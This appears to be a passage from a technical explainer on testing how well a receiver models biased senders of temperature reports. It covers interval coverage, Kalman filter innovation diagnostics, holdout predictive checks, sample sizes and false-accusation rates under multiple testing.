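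The receiver in the third row has no bias term, but it has perfect coverage on single reports because its intervals are wide enough to contain the error it can't correct. With ten reports on one room, it treats the bias as ten independent errors, and its coverage falls sharply. A test should therefore include repeated reports on the same fact and record the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

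The second row uses the consider filter, which Zanetti and Bishop analysed, with a prior standard deviation of 2 for the bias. Its coverage is below 90% here because a bias of 3 is larger than most biases under that prior. Coverage would be 90% across many senders whose biases matched the prior.

An interval can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because its centre is in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to estimate causal effects from data, distinguishes these two kinds of miss. Every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's contained it 46% of the time. Coverage fell from 79% with clean measurements to 29% with the worst ones. Intervals that were too narrow caused all the misses with clean measurements, but 39% of the misses with the worst measurements came from intervals centred in the wrong place.

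Widening the intervals can fix coverage in both cases, but it doesn't correct a misplaced centre. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found that language models' intervals for rough numerical estimates also contained the true value too rarely, and corrected them with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to find how wide the intervals need to be. For the constant-offset sender, an interval centred on the raw report would have to extend 4.3 degrees each way to reach 90% coverage, but only 1.6 degrees if the receiver subtracted the bias first.

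The tester can also compare the receiver's estimate of the bias with the true bias, if it is known. For a real sender, whose true bias is unknown, the tester can add 2 degrees to the recorded reports and see how much the bias estimate changes. If the receiver has ten checked claims and gives the bias a prior standard deviation of 2 degrees, its bias estimate should rise by 1.95 degrees. If it has only reports on one room, even an unlimited number of them would raise the bias estimate by just 1 degree, and its temperature estimate would also rise by 1 degree.

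The last measure is how often the receiver judges honest senders to be biased, for example because its 95% interval for b excludes zero. The test should include both honest and biased senders, since people in the art-gallery experiment misjudged neutral agencies when slanted ones were also present.

### Why filter diagnostics miss a constant offset

Engineers usually test a Kalman filter on its prediction errors, or innovations. If the model is right, these errors are uncorrelated over time and as large as the filter expects. The standard measure of their size is the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

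NIS = (report − predicted report)² / predicted variance

If the model is correct, NIS averages 1 per report. In *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, Piché (2014) explains that engineers can use the NIS test while a filter is running because the test doesn't require the true state. The test detects wrong noise levels well when there are enough data. In one of Piché's simulations, where the noise variance was ten times what the filter assumed, the test detected the error in 95% of time steps with five measurements per step and in 27% with one.

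A receiver can't detect a constant offset from the reports alone, because an honest sender in a warmer room could send the same reports. The receiver calculates its predictions from those reports, so its prediction errors would be the same in both cases.

Only the receiver's prior can make an offset look surprising. For n reports on one fixed temperature, Piché shows that the total NIS is

nv/σ² + d²/(σ²/n + prior variance)

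where v is the variance of the reports around their own average and d is the distance from that average to the prior mean. The offset cancels out of the first term. With ten reports from the constant-offset sender on a room at 20, and a prior of 20 ± 2, the first term averages 9 and the second 2.2. The total of 11.2 looks normal, since a correct model would average 10 and stay between 3.2 and 20.5 in 95% of cases. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the second term stays near 2.2 while the normal range gets wider.

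If the prior's standard deviation were only 0.5, the total would be about 35 and the test would raise an alarm. But a receiver that knows the temperature this well already has a reference, and the alarm wouldn't show whether the sender or the prior was wrong.

A related statistic, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), compares the receiver's estimate with the true state. It should also average 1 here, but for a receiver that assumes b = 0, it averages about 89 after the same ten reports. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a simulated drone tracker, with NIS below its expected value and NEES above. Changing the assumed measurement noise couldn't fix both, because it moves the two statistics in the same direction. Krigman, Smith and Tipton (2007), in *Monitoring of sensor covariance consistency*,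 likewise recommend using the state estimates to test for sensor bias and the innovations to check the scale of the noise.

Innovations are more useful when the receiver has its own forecast. Weather centres, for example, routinely compare their forecasts with measurements. In *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation*, Dee describes a satellite channel whose average gap from the forecast changed by 5 to 7 degrees over the year. The gap alone couldn't show whether the channel or the forecast model was biased. Dee attributed the change to the model because it was known to have seasonal errors at that height and other instruments confirmed that the channel was accurate.

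A varying bias can also leave a pattern over time. Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* shows a strong daily cycle in the gaps between forecast temperatures and those measured by weather balloons. Near the ground, the forecast model may have understated the temperature difference between day and night. Higher up, sunlight probably warmed the balloons' instruments.

### Predictive checks on held-out claims

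A predictive check tests whether a fitted model generates data that look like the real data. The tester chooses a feature, such as the average error, simulates many data sets from the model, and calculates the share in which the feature is at least as large as in the real data. A share near 0 or 1 is evidence against the model. An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, so a wrong model can pass because it was fitted to those data.

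*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) avoids this by fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it on the rest. The paper proves that, with enough data and under standard conditions, a correct model fails a check at the 5% level only 5% of the time. One example fitted 100 coefficients to 50 observations. When the prior was too loose, the model fitted those observations closely but predicted new ones badly. The held-out check rejected this model, but the ordinary check did not.

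Holding out claims leaves fewer for learning the bias, which is a problem when few claims can be checked. The receiver can instead predict each checked claim from all the others. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that the results are then not independent, so standard tests reject wrong models too rarely. They propose tests that account for this dependence.

The tester can take each held-out report and calculate the probability that the receiver's model gave to a report at or below that value, given the true temperature. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each kind of bias that the model leaves out produces a different pattern.

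With the constant-offset sender, a receiver that assumes σ = 1 and no bias gets 91% of its values above 0.95. If it has instead learned a variance of 10, about two thirds of the values fall between 0.74 and 0.90. The larger variance makes each error unsurprising, but almost all the errors are still on one side.

With the stake-dependent sender and an assumed σ of 1, about 32% of the values are above 0.95 and another 32% are below 0.05. According to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), a bias that depends on circumstances can produce this U shape, though people often take it as a sign that the model assumes too little noise. Plotting the values separately for each stake would show high values where the sender gains from a high reading and low values where it gains from a low one.

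The inverted sender's errors can be spread evenly around an average of zero, and a receiver that has learned a variance of 17 describes their overall distribution correctly. The tester can find the problem by plotting the errors against the true temperature. The errors fall by two degrees for each one-degree rise in temperature.

For the slanted sender, the tester should compare the expected and actual rates of "hot" reports separately for hot and cold rooms. A receiver that has learned only that the sender is 70% accurate expects "hot" for 70% of hot rooms and 30% of cold ones. The actual rates are 90% and 50%, so "hot" is more common than expected in both. The honest sender shows no pattern in any of these comparisons once the receiver has learned its noise.

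Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) show in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that plots that smooth the data into a curve can hide sharp limits, for example when a seller's scores pile up at the top of a ten-point scale. They often prefer plots that represent the data as a hundred dots.

A clean result on these checks doesn't extend to other claims if the sender could predict which ones the tester would use.

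### How many checks a test needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a sender's average error differs from zero in either direction. A two-sided 5% test wrongly flags an honest sender 5% of the time. With 80% power, it catches a sender with a given bias 80% of the time. If σ is known, the number of checked claims required is, according to Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*,

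n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/b²

For a bias half as large as the noise, this gives 31.4, so the tester needs 32 checked claims. The tester needs 8 if the bias is as large as the noise, and 126 if it is a quarter as large. If the tester has to estimate σ, the 32 rises to about 34. If instead the reference is as noisy as the sender, the 32 rises to 63.

These numbers apply to a constant bias. The stake-dependent sender has an average error of zero, so the tester would first have to multiply each error by the stake, as the sender model does, and count only the claims in which the sender has a stake.

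### False accusations

Testing more senders leads to more false accusations. If 20 honest senders each face a separate 5% test, the chance that the tester wrongly accuses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 honest senders, the tester should expect five false accusations. Retesting a sender after every new check also raises the risk of a false accusation.

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of senders keeps the chance of any false accusation below 5%. For 20 senders, each test uses a threshold of 0.25%, and detecting a bias half as large as the noise takes 60 checked claims per sender instead of 32.

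A less strict aim is to limit the share of accusations that are false. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* credits this measure, the false discovery rate, to a 1995 paper by Benjamini and Hochberg. Suppose 10 of 100 senders have a bias half as large as the noise, and the tester checks 32 claims from each sender. Testing each sender at the 5% level would catch about 8 of the 10 biased senders and wrongly accuse 4 or 5 of the 90 unbiased ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. That might be acceptable if an accusation only led to more checks, but not if it led the receiver to drop the sender.

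Stricter thresholds give little protection against a faulty reference. If the tester's thermometer reads half a degree low, an unbiased sender with σ = 1 appears to read half a degree high, and a 5% test with 32 checks will flag it about 80% of the time. When most senders seem biased by the same amount in the same direction, the tester should check the thermometer first.
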